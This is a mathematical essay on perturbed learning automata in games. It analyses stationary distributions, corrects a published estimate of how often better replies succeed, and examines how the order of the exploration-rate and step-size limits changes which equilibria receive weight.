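Chasparis computes the stationary distribution with a formula from Freidlin and Wentzell's *Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems*. A tree rooted at the profile α is a set of arrows between profiles. One arrow leaves every profile except α, and following the arrows leads to α from anywhere. Multiply the transition probabilities along the arrows of each tree, and let R_α be the sum of these products over all trees rooted at α. The weight of α is then

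π_α = R_α / Σ_β R_β.

Only trees whose arrows change a single player's action contribute. In the Typewriter Game these arrows connect the four profiles in a ring, because (A,A) and (B,B) differ in both actions, as do (A,B) and (B,A). Leaving out one link of the ring gives a tree, so each profile is the root of four trees. One tree rooted at (A,A) has the arrows (B,B)→(A,B), (A,B)→(A,A) and (B,A)→(A,A). Its product is s(3→2)·s(2→4)·s(2→4), times a factor of 1/4 for each arrow that appears in every tree and cancels. Adding the trees and dropping common factors gives these relative weights:

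- (A,A): s(2→4)·s(3→2)
- (B,B): s(2→3)·s(4→2)
- (A,B) and (B,A): s(3→2)·s(4→2) each

It remains to find the success probabilities. Let h(x) be the probability that the player settles on the new action when its strategy gives that action probability x. One round of play without trembles gives

h(x) = x·h(x + εb(1 − x)) + (1 − x)·h(x − εax),

with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The update after the tremble leaves the new action with probability εb, so s(a→b) = h(εb). Solving this equation numerically for ε = 0.1 gives s(2→4) = 0.84, s(2→3) = 0.64, s(3→2) = 0.035 and s(4→2) = 0.013. The weights are therefore about 77% for (A,A), 21% for (B,B), and 1.1% each for (A,B) and (B,A).

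### The published estimate

Chasparis doesn't solve for h. The journal paper asserts that the success probability equals the probability of the shortest path, on which the player repeats the new action in every round. For small ε, it approximates this probability by

exp(−η/(εb)),

where η approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, as the target neighbourhood around the new corner shrinks. The current payoff a doesn't appear. According to this estimate, a player is as likely to move from 4 to 2 as from 1 to 2.

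The paper then assigns each arrow a resistance of 1/(εb) and each tree the sum of its arrows' resistances. Its general theorem states that, as ε goes to 0, only the profiles whose trees have the least resistance keep any weight. The paper applies this to coordination games, which it defines as games where a player's best response never makes another player worse off, and concludes that only pure Nash equilibria keep any weight in these games. Chasparis (2025) notes in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* that this result doesn't determine the relative frequencies of the equilibria.

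The estimate is far too low for better replies. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a player who gets 1 tries an action that pays 2. If x is the new action's probability, its expected value after one more round is

x + ε(b − a)·x(1 − x),

which is never below x when b exceeds a. A process whose expected next value is never below its present value is a submartingale. This one is bounded and ends at 0 or 1, so its expected final value is the probability of success. That value can't be below the starting value εb. The player therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.2, while the published estimate is 0.0003.

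Part of the gap comes from the approximation, since the player repeats the new action forever with probability 0.0034. Most comes from ignoring all other paths. Chasparis correctly shows that reaching the new corner takes at least as many plays of the new action as on the shortest path. But the proof then treats each of these plays as if it had to come in the next round. A player who goes back to the old action still gives the new one some probability, and can try it again many rounds later.

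The August 2026 revision of the paper on weakly acyclic games keeps the estimate for better replies, and its proof repeats this step. Its estimate for moves to a lower payoff is new and applies only to the aspiration-based rule.

The error has little effect on the weights in the Typewriter Game. At ε = 0.1, the published estimate gives 78% and 20% to the two coordinated profiles and 1.3% to each miscoordinated profile, which is close to the correct weights. This is because the weights in this game depend only on the ratios between opposite moves. The estimates of s(2→4) and s(4→2) are both about 50 times too low, so their ratio is nearly correct.

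In other games the error changes the answer:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 10, 2 | 10, 1 |
| Row plays B | 5, 4 | 5, 8 |

The row player always does better with A, and the column player's best response to A is A, so (A,A) is the only Nash equilibrium. A sequence of better replies leads to it from every other profile. The least resistant tree rooted at (A,B) follows the path (A,A) → (B,A) → (B,B) → (A,B) and has a resistance of (1/5 + 1/8 + 1/10)/ε = 0.425/ε. The minimum resistance is 0.55/ε for trees rooted at (A,A), and 0.525/ε and 0.65/ε for those rooted at the other two profiles. The general theorem therefore selects (A,B), even though the column player could double its payoff there by switching to A. This isn't a coordination game in Chasparis's sense, because the row player's best response can hurt the column player.

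### How often a better reply succeeds

The corrected probabilities below don't appear in Chasparis's papers, but they follow from the learning rule in a few steps. For small ε, the early use of the new action resembles a branching process, a model of a population in which each individual has a random number of offspring. The individuals here are the rounds in which the player takes the new action.

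1. While the new action's probability x is small, each play of it raises x by about εb.
2. In almost all the rounds that follow, the player takes the old action, which multiplies x by 1 − εa. After k such rounds, the original rise still contributes εb(1 − εa)^k to the chance of taking the new action.
3. These contributions add up to εb/(εa) = b/a. Each play of the new action therefore causes b/a further plays on average. Each contribution is tiny, so the number of plays caused is approximately Poisson distributed.
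4. The rises from different plays simply add up while x is small, so each play causes further plays almost independently of the others.
5. Let ζ be the probability that the line of plays started by the tremble never dies out. The line dies out only if every play that the first one causes has a line that dies out. For a Poisson number with mean b/a, this has probability exp(−(b/a)ζ).

Hence

1 − ζ = exp(−(b/a)·ζ).

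If b is larger than a, this equation has one positive solution, which is 0.80 for b/a = 2 and 0.58 for b/a = 1.5. If the line dies out, the player returns to the old action. In the limit of small ε, the probability of success therefore can't exceed ζ.

It can't be less likely either, whatever the step size. Consider the quantity exp(−ζx/(εa)), which is 1 at x = 0 and close to 0 at x = 1 when ε is small. One round multiplies its expected value by

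F(x) = x·(1 − ζ)^(1−x) + (1 − x)·e^(ζx),

because the equation for ζ turns exp(−ζb(1 − x)/a) into (1 − ζ)^(1−x). The aim is to show that F(x) is at most 1.

1. Multiply F(x) by e^(−ζx). The claim becomes x·(1 − ζ)^(1−x)·(e^(−ζ))^x + 1 − x ≤ e^(−ζx).
2. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so (1 − ζ)^(1−x)·(e^(−ζ))^x is at most (1 − x)(1 − ζ) + x·e^(−ζ).
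3. The left side of the claim is therefore at most 1 − ζx + x²(e^(−ζ) − 1 + ζ).
4. Let g(t) = (e^(−t) − 1 + t)/t², which decreases as t grows. The bound in step 3 equals 1 − ζx + ζ²x²·g(ζ), and the right side of the claim equals 1 − ζx + ζ²x²·g(ζx). Since ζx is at most ζ, the right side is at least as large.

The expected value of exp(−ζx/(εa)) therefore never rises. It starts at exp(−ζb/a) = 1 − ζ and ends at 1 whenever the player returns to the old action, so the player returns with probability at most 1 − ζ. A better reply succeeds with probability at least ζ at every permitted step size, and this probability tends to ζ as ε goes to 0. At ε = 0.1, the numerical values are 0.84 and 0.64, above their lower bounds of 0.80 and 0.58. For the player who moves from 1 to 2, the numerical value is about 0.82.

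### Moves to an equal or lower payoff

If the new action has the same payoff as the old one, the expected value of x stays constant from round to round, so the success probability equals the starting value of x, εb.

If the new action pays less, the player succeeds only if the old, better action dies out. The argument above applies with the roles of the two actions exchanged. Let ζ now solve 1 − ζ = exp(−(a/b)ζ). The old action starts with probability 1 − εb, so it dies out with probability at most

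exp(−ζ(1 − εb)/(εb)) = e^ζ · exp(−ζ/(εb)).

The probability of moving to a lower payoff therefore shrinks exponentially as 1/ε grows. For the move from 4 to 2, it is at most 0.04 when ε = 0.1 and at most about 10^−17 when ε = 0.01.

The bound doesn't give the exact rate. To estimate it, suppose that h grows like exp(θx/ε) near a given x. Dividing the equation for h by h(x) gives

x·e^(θb(1−x)) + (1 − x)·e^(−θax) = 1.

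For b < a, this has one positive solution θ(x) at each x between 0 and 1. Since h must reach 1 at x = 1, its value near x = 0 falls like exp(−I/ε), where I is the integral of θ(x) from 0 to 1. This calculation is heuristic, but Freidlin and Wentzell's theory of rare escapes makes it precise. The calculation gives I = 0.49 for the move from 4 to 2 and 0.33 for the move from 3 to 2. If a and b are close, I is approximately 2(a − b)/(ab).

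In the Typewriter Game, leaving (A,A) therefore becomes increasingly hard relative to leaving (B,B) as ε shrinks. The ratio of (A,A)'s weight to (B,B)'s grows roughly like exp(0.16/ε), so (A,A) receives all the weight as ε goes to 0. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) makes a similar comparison for risk-sensitive populations. If their dynamics have exactly two attracting states, selection depends on which state is harder to escape.

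### Where the weight gathers

As ε goes to 0, the finite chain approaches one that moves only by better replies. Any limit of the finite chain's stationary distributions is a stationary distribution of this simpler chain. Such a limit gives no weight to a profile if better replies can lead away from it to a profile from which they cannot return. All the weight therefore falls on sets of profiles that better replies cannot leave and within which they can lead from any profile to any other.

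A pure Nash equilibrium is by itself a minimal set closed under better replies. In a weakly acyclic game there are no other such sets, because better replies lead from every profile to an equilibrium. Only pure Nash equilibria then keep positive weight as ε goes to zero, even if some of them aren't strict. Moves between equally good actions have probability of order ε, so they may affect which equilibria keep weight, but play returns to an equilibrium from any other profile much faster than it leaves the set of equilibria.

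Chasparis's conclusion about coordination games therefore holds despite the error in its proof. In these games, a best response that strictly raises one player's payoff lowers nobody else's, so a sequence of such responses can't return to an earlier profile and must end at a Nash equilibrium. These games are therefore weakly acyclic. Chasparis later introduced the aspiration-based rule to extend the guarantee from coordination games to all weakly acyclic games. By the argument above, the original rule already provides that guarantee if λ goes to 0 first and ε second.

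If a game isn't weakly acyclic, some profiles that aren't equilibria keep weight, as all four do in matching pennies. They can even take all the weight from a strict equilibrium. In the next game, each player has a third action, C:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.9, 0.5 |
| Row plays tails | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0.9, 0.5 |
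| Row plays C | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

(C,C) is a strict equilibrium and the only pure one. But a player can leave it by moving from 1 to 0.9, for which I is about 0.22. The easiest way to leave the cycle of heads and tails is for the current loser to move from 1 to 0.5, for which I is about 1.97. As ε goes to 0, players leave (C,C) far more easily than they leave the cycle, so the weight on (C,C) goes to 0 and, by symmetry, the weight on each of the four profiles in the cycle goes to 1/4.

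### Sink equilibria

Goemans and colleagues introduced sink equilibria while studying how inefficient the outcomes of selfish play can be. A sink equilibrium is a set of mutually reachable profiles that no arrow leaves in a graph of players' responses. Goemans and colleagues used the graph of best responses, while Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, use the graph of better or equal responses, where an arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player switches and doesn't lose by it.

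Hakim and colleagues study noisy replicator dynamics, in which players take small, randomly disturbed steps towards a best response. They approximate this process near a pure profile by a Markov chain in which each move's probability is proportional to the mover's gain in payoff. Perturbed learning automata behave similarly when gains are small, because ζ is then about 2(b − a)/a. Hakim and colleagues also let players move between equally good actions, but with an infinitesimal probability. They justify this by showing that a random walk with steps of size σ takes on the order of 1/σ² rounds to cross the edge. Under the learning rule, the corresponding probability is εb, which also vanishes with the step size.

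The two models differ in whether play can leave a sink. In noisy replicator dynamics, an action whose probability has fallen to zero stays at zero despite the noise, so play remains in the first sink it reaches, and the outcome depends on where it started. Hakim and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of reaching each sink from a given starting distribution. If the starting profiles are pure, this takes little more time than reading the graph. In learning automata, trembles allow play to leave every sink. The starting point therefore doesn't matter in the long run, and the weights of the sinks depend on how hard they are to leave.

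Other work connects sink equilibria with the attractors of the replicator equation, which are sets of states that draw in all nearby solutions. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) traces this research to a 2019 paper by Papadimitriou and Piliouras. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), every attractor of the replicator equation contains a sink equilibrium, and a zero-sum game has exactly one sink equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle of profiles always gives rise to an attractor.

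The better-reply graph is relevant in both limits, but the results describe different behaviour. An attractor of the replicator equation may contain many mixed strategy profiles, but learning automata spend almost no time at these profiles if λ goes to 0 first.

### A network of six nodes

Chasparis illustrates the coordination theorem with a simulation of network formation. Six nodes form a ring, and each can link to either, both or neither of its two neighbours. A link carries information from the neighbour to the node that set it up. A node's payoff is the number of other nodes whose information reaches it, directly or through intermediaries, minus 1/2 for each of its own links. The step size and the exploration rate are both 0.005.

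The players end up in a wheel, in which each node has one link and information travels around the ring in one direction. Every node gets 5 − 1/2 = 4.5, the highest possible payoff. The theorem predicts only that some Nash equilibrium emerges, so Chasparis takes the result as a sign that stronger theorems are possible.

The corrected probabilities explain why the wheel wins. The ring has eight Nash networks: two wheels, one in each direction, and six lines, in which information travels both ways but one pair of neighbours has no link. The wheels are strict equilibria, since a node that deviates gets at most 4. The lines aren't strict:

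1. The node at one end of a line gets 4.5 from its single link. If it links to the node at the other end instead, it still hears from everybody and again gets 4.5. A tremble into this action succeeds with probability εb = 0.0225.
2. Information can now travel all the way around the ring. The four nodes in the middle of the old line each have a link they no longer need.
3. Each of them gains 1/2 by dropping that link, which is a better reply. Once all four have done so, the network is a wheel.

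To leave a wheel, a node must settle on a lower payoff. The easiest such move is from 4.5 to 4, for which I is about 0.056. At ε = 0.005, this move succeeds with probability on the order of exp(−11), or about 1 in 60,000. The wheels therefore receive almost all the weight if λ is small enough, and all of it as ε goes to 0.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears. The theorem assumes that players settle before the next tremble. With six nodes and λ = 0.005, somebody trembles every 34 rounds on average. After a tremble, a node that gets 4.5 per round needs about 44 rounds to reduce the new action's probability by a factor of 2.7, so the effects of trembles overlap. The game also violates the assumption of positive payoffs, because a node without links gets 0. Chasparis overlooks this case and shows only that a node with at least one link has a positive payoff.

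### Which equilibrium survives

The best-known results on selection by rare mistakes come from 1993. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a population whose members play better strategies more often but occasionally mutate. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young studied players who respond to a sample of past play and sometimes make errors. In symmetric coordination games with two players and two actions, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one where a player loses more by deviating alone. Hakim and colleagues regard Young's paper as a precursor of their approach for games whose sink equilibria are pure equilibria.

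In these models, whether an equilibrium survives as mistakes become rare depends on how many mistakes it takes to dislodge it. If one equilibrium takes two mistakes to dislodge and another takes three, only the second survives. Learning automata, by contrast, need only one tremble to leave any profile, so λ cancels out and selection depends on ε.

The 2026 revision applies the published estimate to symmetric games with two actions and concludes that only a risk-dominant equilibrium can survive under the original rule. It simulates one such game, in which both players get 5 at (A,A) and 4 at (B,B). If they choose different actions, the player who chooses A gets 1 and the other gets 3. A player who deviates alone loses 2 from (A,A) and 3 from (B,B), so (B,B) is risk-dominant. Consistent with the conclusion, the players rarely chose (A,A) in repeated runs with ε = 0.06 and λ = 0.04.

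But Chasparis's general conclusion is false. Suppose both players get 10 at (A,A) and 4 at (B,B), while a player who chooses A against B gets 2 and the other gets 7. A player who deviates loses 3 at (A,A) and 2 at (B,B), so (A,A) is risk-dominant, and it also has the higher payoff. A player can leave (A,A) by switching to B and getting 7 instead of 10. The shortest path alone gives this switch a probability of at least exp(−0.235/ε). To leave (B,B), a player has to switch to A and get 2 instead of 4, which has a probability of at most 2.22·exp(−0.398/ε). Leaving (A,A) is far more likely when ε is small, so (B,B) receives all the weight. The proposition behind Chasparis's conclusion doesn't cover this case, because it requires that when (A,A) is risk-dominant, a player who chooses B against A gets no more than one who chooses A against B, and here they get 7 and 2.

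This happens because high payoffs produce large steps, which make a strategy's path more erratic. A loss of 3 out of 10 is easier to overcome by chance than a loss of 2 out of 4. Adding a constant to all payoffs can therefore change which equilibrium receives all the weight in the limit. If we add 100 to every payoff in this game, I is about 0.00051 for leaving (A,A) and 0.00038 for leaving (B,B), so all the weight goes to (A,A). Such constants don't affect risk dominance, which depends on differences between payoffs.

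### Noise that depends on the state

Bergin and Lipman (1996) showed in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that if mutation rates may differ between states, a suitable choice of rates can select any stationary distribution of the process without mutations. Selecting one equilibrium through rare mistakes therefore requires an assumption about how mistake rates compare across states, such as uniform noise.

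Perturbed learning automata are especially sensitive to this assumption because every pure profile is stationary without trembles. A profile loses weight if players tremble more often near it. In the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.1, if players tremble ten times as often near (A,A) as elsewhere, the weight on (A,A) falls from 77% to about 25% and the weight on (B,B) rises from 21% to about 68%. If they instead tremble with probability λ² near (A,B) and λ elsewhere, the weight on (A,B) approaches 100% as λ goes to 0.

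State-dependent noise can also help select equilibria. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) makes the probability that a player explores depend on the value the player currently obtains. Players also test their beliefs about the others, which rules out beliefs that don't match actual play. In the simplest version, the long-run outcomes are the approximate Nash equilibria in which the worst-off player does best. In these states, the highest exploration probability among the players is as low as possible.

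## When the order of the limits changes the answer

Whether an exploration rate counts as small depends on the step size. At the same rate of one tremble in a thousand rounds, a player may hold a nearly pure strategy or an almost even mixture. The simplest example is a single player with two actions that both have payoff u, because the whole long-run distribution then has a formula.

### One player with two equally good actions

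Let y be the probability of the first action in the player's strategy. The player actually takes that action with probability σ = (1 − λ)y + λ/2. Taking it raises y by εu(1 − y), and taking the other action lowers y by εuy. In one round, the change in y therefore has

- an average of εu(σ − y) = εuλ(1/2 − y), and
- a variance of (εu)²σ(1 − σ), or roughly (εu)²y(1 − y) when λ is small.

The average change in the strategy comes entirely from trembles, which pull it towards the even mixture. The variance comes mostly from the player's ordinary random choices and is almost zero at the pure strategies, so a strategy that gets close to one tends to stay there.

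For small ε, y behaves like a continuous random process with this average and variance. In the long run, as much probability must cross each value of y upwards as downwards. If f is the long-run density, this means that

εuλ(1/2 − y)·f = ½ · d/dy [(εu)²y(1 − y)·f].

Write g for y(1 − y)·f. The equation becomes

g′/g = (λ/(εu)) · (1 − 2y)/(y(1 − y)).

The last fraction is the derivative of log(y(1 − y)), so g is proportional to y(1 − y) raised to the power λ/(εu). Dividing by y(1 − y) gives a density f proportional to

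(y(1 − y))^(λ/(εu) − 1).

If λ is below εu, the exponent is negative and the density concentrates near the two pure strategies. If λ equals εu, every strategy is equally likely. If λ is above εu, the density peaks at the even mixture. In the following table, λ is 0.001 and only the step size changes.

| εu | λ/(εu) | Shape of the density | Time within 0.05 of a pure strategy | Time with y between 0.4 and 0.6 |
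|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | piles up at the pure strategies | 76% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 1 | flat | 10% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | peaks at the even mixture | below 0.001% | 63% |

The formula becomes exact as λ and ε go to 0 at a fixed ratio. It gives λ/(2εu + 4λ) as the average of y(1 − y), which agrees with the earlier exact formula when εu is small.

The ratio λ/(εu) compares the speed of the trembles' pull towards the middle with the speed of random movement. Random movement alone takes on the order of 1/(εu)² rounds to carry a strategy from the middle to one of the ends, and trembles take on the order of 1/(εuλ) rounds to pull it back. Reducing ε slows both, but it slows the random movement more, so at any fixed λ the pull towards the middle dominates once ε is small enough.

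The player's strategy is nearly pure most of the time only if λ is much smaller than εu. When λ/(εu) is small, the player spends about δ^(λ/(εu)) of the time within a small distance δ of a pure strategy. For the player to be within 0.05 of a pure strategy 95% of the time, λ must be about a sixtieth of εu.

Chasparis states the theorem on coordination games for "ε ↓ 0 and λ ↓ 0" without saying which goes first, although the argument sends λ to 0 first. For the six-node simulation, he requires only that both be sufficiently small, and sets both to 0.005. With a payoff of u = 4.5, λ/(εu) is 0.22. At that ratio, a player with two equally good actions would be within 0.05 of a pure strategy only about 55% of the time. The wheel that emerged in the simulation is a strict equilibrium, so payoff differences help hold the strategies in place.

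### Matching pennies when λ goes to 0 first

In matching pennies, no pure profile is an equilibrium, so one player can always gain by switching. Suppose λ goes to 0 at a fixed ε, and the players have settled on heads–heads, where the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. The column player trembles into tails with probability λ/2 per round and then settles on it with probability about 0.8, the success probability for a move from 1 to 2. The row player can also tremble into tails, but its payoff would fall from 2 to 1, and settling on that lower payoff becomes exponentially unlikely as ε shrinks.

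The other three pure profiles also have one winner and one loser, with the same payoffs and probabilities, so the finite chain leaves all four at the same rates and each gets weight 1/4. Play mostly follows the cycle of better replies: heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads and back. For small ε, the players stay at each profile for about 2.5/λ rounds on average.

These weights are exactly 1/4 at every permitted step size. Sending ε to 0 afterwards doesn't change them.

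### Matching pennies when ε goes to 0 first

If ε goes to 0 at a fixed λ, the mean-field equation determines where the weight goes. Chasparis's papers don't contain the calculation, but it follows directly from the learning rule. Let x and y be the probabilities of heads in the row and column players' strategies, and let a = x − 1/2 and b = y − 1/2 be their deviations from the even mixture. The equation becomes

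da/dt = −1.5λa + (1 − λ)b/2 − 2(1 − λ)²a²b,

db/dt = −1.5λb − (1 − λ)a/2 + 2(1 − λ)²ab².

Close to the mixed equilibrium, the last term in each line is negligible. The remaining linear equations have eigenvalues −1.5λ ± i(1 − λ)/2, whose negative real part gives the inward spirals described earlier.

This covers only small deviations. To show that solutions from everywhere reach the equilibrium, take

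V = −log(x(1 − x)) − log(y(1 − y)),

which is smallest at the even mixture and grows without limit towards the edges of the square. Inserting the equation gives

dV/dt = −λ · [a²(3 − 4(1 − λ)ab)/(1/4 − a²) + b²(3 + 4(1 − λ)ab)/(1/4 − b²)].

Since a and b lie between −1/2 and 1/2, ab lies between −1/4 and 1/4, and both factors containing it are at least 2. So V falls everywhere except at the mixed equilibrium. A solution that starts on an edge moves into the interior immediately, because trembles raise any probability that is zero. Every solution therefore converges to the mixed equilibrium. At λ = 0 the derivative is zero, so V stays constant and the solutions run in closed loops.

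For every fixed λ > 0, all the weight therefore goes to the even mixture as ε goes to 0, so sending λ to 0 afterwards doesn't change the result. If λ goes to 0 first, the even mixture gets no weight.

When ε is positive, the players fluctuate around the equilibrium. Each round's random step adds about 5ε²/8 to the expected square of each player's deviation, and the trembles remove a fraction 3λε of that expected square. These effects balance when the variance of each player's probability of heads is 5ε/(24λ). With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, the standard deviation is about 0.046. With λ = ε, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.46, close to the largest possible value of 0.5, so the players are no longer near the equilibrium and the linear approximation fails.

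Here too, the outcome depends on the ratio of λ to ε. If both go to 0 with λ = cε, the random steps and the pull stay in the same proportion, and the players' strategies remain spread out. Each value of c therefore gives a different answer between the two extremes.

### Time averages

In matching pennies the two limits give the same frequencies of play. Each of the four action profiles occurs in a quarter of all rounds. The agreement results from the symmetry of the game, and it disappears if the row player gets 4 for matching on heads:

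| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays tails | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player plays heads with probability 1/2. The column player plays heads with probability 1/4, because both of the row player's actions then have an expected payoff of 1.75.

When λ goes to 0 first and then ε, the finite chain follows the same cycle of better replies as before. From three of the profiles, the loser can raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by switching, and the switch succeeds with probability 0.797. From tails–heads, the row player can raise their payoff from 1 to 4, and the switch succeeds with probability 0.980. The time spent at each profile is inversely proportional to these probabilities, so tails–heads gets 21.3% of the weight and the other three get 26.2% each. The column player plays heads about 48% of the time,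 almost twice as often as in equilibrium. The row player's average payoff is 2.05, compared with 1.75 in equilibrium.

If ε goes to 0 first, the column player's frequency of heads does approach 25%. The function V no longer works, but a different argument does. Write x and y again for the two probabilities of heads, and divide both players' rates of change by x(1 − x)y(1 − y). This changes how fast solutions move but not the paths they follow. The divergence of the rescaled equation, which is the rate at which small areas expand, then gets the contribution

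−λ · [U_heads/(2x²) + U_tails/(2(1 − x)²)] / (y(1 − y))

from the row player, where U_heads and U_tails are its expected payoffs. The column player contributes a similar term. Both are negative, so small areas shrink everywhere. A closed loop would enclose an area that the motion carries onto itself, which is impossible if areas shrink, so there are no loops.

The solutions must therefore converge to rest points, and here there is only one. The row player's rest value of x rises with y, while the column player's rest value of y falls with x, so the two curves cross once. When λ = 0.01, the row player plays heads about 51% of the time at this rest point, and the column player does so about 25% of the time. As λ goes to 0, the rest point approaches the mixed equilibrium.

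The argument against loops works in any two-player game with two actions each, positive payoffs and a constant λ. It doesn't extend to games with more actions, where solutions of the replicator equation can spiral away from a mixed equilibrium and a sufficiently small λ doesn't reverse this. Taking ε to 0 first therefore doesn't guarantee that play gathers at the equilibrium in these games.

### Why small steps follow the mean-field equation

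The step from the equation to the invariant measure relies on a general theorem about processes with a constant step size. Roth and Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions*, credit a 1998 paper by Benaïm with the theorem for equations with smooth right-hand sides, such as the one for perturbed learning automata. They extend it to rules under which the average motion can jump, such as always choosing a best response.

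A point is recurrent if a solution that starts there keeps coming back arbitrarily close to it. Rest points are recurrent, and so are all points on a closed loop. The theorem states that as ε goes to 0, the invariant measures concentrate on the closure of the set of recurrent points. The proof can be outlined in four steps:

1. Over any fixed stretch of time T, or T/ε rounds, the players' strategies stay close to a solution of the equation with a probability that tends to 1. The random parts of the updates average zero and largely cancel.
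2. Start the process from its invariant measure. Its distribution doesn't change during those T/ε rounds.
3. By step 1, following the equation for time T must therefore leave any weak limit of the invariant measures unchanged.
4. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, a measure that the equation leaves unchanged gives probability 1 to the closure of the recurrent points.

In matching pennies with λ > 0, the mixed equilibrium is the only recurrent point, so it gets all the weight. At λ = 0, every point inside the square is recurrent because it lies on a loop or is the mixed equilibrium, and every corner is recurrent because it is a rest point. The other points on the edges are not recurrent, since they move to a corner and never return. But loops pass arbitrarily close to them, so the closure of the recurrent points is the whole square. The theorem then excludes nothing, so it is consistent with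 the fact that without trembles all invariant measures sit at the corners.

The theorem also doesn't determine how the weight divides among several recurrent points. In the Typewriter Game with λ = 0.01, these are the rest points near (A,A) and (B,B) and the unstable one near the mixed equilibrium. The theorem by itself permits any weighting of the three. In 2011, Chasparis and colleagues similarly complained that an earlier constant-step analysis of potential games didn't describe the limiting invariant distribution explicitly.

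Roth and Sandholm distinguish two kinds of convergence. In the medium run, the process comes close to a set and stays there for any fixed length of time, with probability tending to 1 as the steps shrink. In the long run, the invariant measures concentrate on the set. Medium-run convergence doesn't imply long-run convergence. In matching pennies without trembles, for example, players with small steps follow the loops of the replicator equation for any fixed length of time, but they eventually settle at a corner.

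In *Constant step stochastic approximations involving differential inclusions*, Bianchi, Hachem and Salim take the limits in the same order, letting the number of rounds go to infinity before the step size goes to 0. They give conditions that keep the process stable. Learning automata don't need these conditions, because their probabilities always stay between 0 and 1.

### The same reversal in populations

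The closest published parallel is *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012), which models a population of N agents choosing between two strategies. From time to time, an agent observes another and copies its strategy with a probability that depends on payoffs. With a small probability, the agent mutates instead. The mutation rate corresponds to λ and 1/N to ε, since one agent's switch changes the population's shares by 1/N.

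Sandholm builds on work by Binmore and Samuelson, who found that the order of limits matters in Hawk–Dove games. In these games each strategy does better when it is rare, and the only equilibrium is a mixed population. If the population size N goes to infinity first, the invariant measure concentrates on this equilibrium. If the mutation rate goes to 0 first, it concentrates on uniform states, in which everybody uses the same strategy. A large population rarely drifts from the mixed equilibrium to a uniform state, but it needs a mutation to leave a uniform state, and if mutations are rare enough, this happens even less often.

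Sandholm's theorem also determines which uniform state is selected when mutations vanish first. The selection depends on the integral, over all population shares from 0 to 1, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of copying strategy 1 and that of copying strategy 0. As N grows, all the weight goes to strategy 1 if this integral is positive and to strategy 0 if it is negative.

If each strategy has at least one committed agent, who never switches, no strategy can die out. Sandholm proves that both orders of limits then give the same answer, the one obtained by taking N to infinity first. This holds even if the committed agents' share of the population vanishes as N grows.

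That remedy doesn't carry over directly to matching pennies. A fixed number of committed agents makes up a share of the population proportional to 1/N, so the nearest equivalent is a minimum exploration rate proportional to ε. But with λ = cε, the players' strategies remain spread out. Sandholm's result covers a single population with two strategies, where payoffs pull the population towards or away from an equilibrium and can't make it cycle.

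The order also doesn't matter for noisy best-response rules. Sandholm's *Orders of Limits for Stationary Distributions, Stochastic Dominance, and Stochastic Stability* (2010) shows that, in games with two strategies, the long-run weights behave the same way in either order and in all simultaneous limits. Under these rules, agents usually choose the better strategy even if nobody is using it, so a uniform population can change without a mistake, which it can't under imitation.

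The appropriate order depends on the application. Sandholm reports that Binmore and Samuelson argue that people experiment and make mistakes too often for the noise to count as vanishing, so in economic models the population should usually go to infinity first. Genetic mutations may be rare enough to justify taking the noise to zero first. Engineers who program learning automata choose both λ and ε, so they can decide which limit their devices resemble.

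### How long the limits take

Both limits describe play after infinitely many rounds, so they may not be informative about a run unless it is very long. In *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) showed that in the Bush-Mosteller model, early and eventual behaviour can differ substantially, and the mean-field equation can't, in general, approximate the eventual behaviour.

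*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) illustrates how large the difference can be. The players in its model become more likely to repeat an action if the payoff is above a fixed aspiration level, and less likely if it is below. In the prisoner's dilemma they play, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. The aspiration level is 2, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players.

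Without trembles, the players end up cooperating with probability one, but solutions of the mean-field equation lead to a mixed state in which each player cooperates with probability 0.37. The learning rate, or step size, determines how long this state lasts. With a rate of 1/2, almost all of 1,000 simulated pairs were nearly certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. The pairs were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds when the rate was 1/16.

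Trembles make slow learning matter even more. In runs where players chose the wrong action once in 1,000 rounds, a single defection regularly broke up cooperation. Players with a learning rate of 1/2 soon resumed cooperating, while those with a rate of 1/4 usually took much longer. For noise to be negligible in this model, trembles must be rarer than escapes from the mixed state, which become extremely rare as learning slows.

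Perturbed learning automata leave the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies much sooner. Without trembles, their average motion does not bring them back to it, and the random steps raise the expected squared distance from the equilibrium by about 1.25ε² per round. They approach the edge of the square after roughly 0.2/ε² rounds, or about 2,000 rounds when ε = 0.01. In this game, λ only has to be well below ε to count as small.

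Even so, the long-run weights take time to appear. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, players stay at each pure profile for about 25,000 rounds on average. These stays vary so much in length that the share of time at a given profile typically lies within 2 percentage points of 25% only after roughly 470 stays, or 12 million rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the same player would often win nearly every round.

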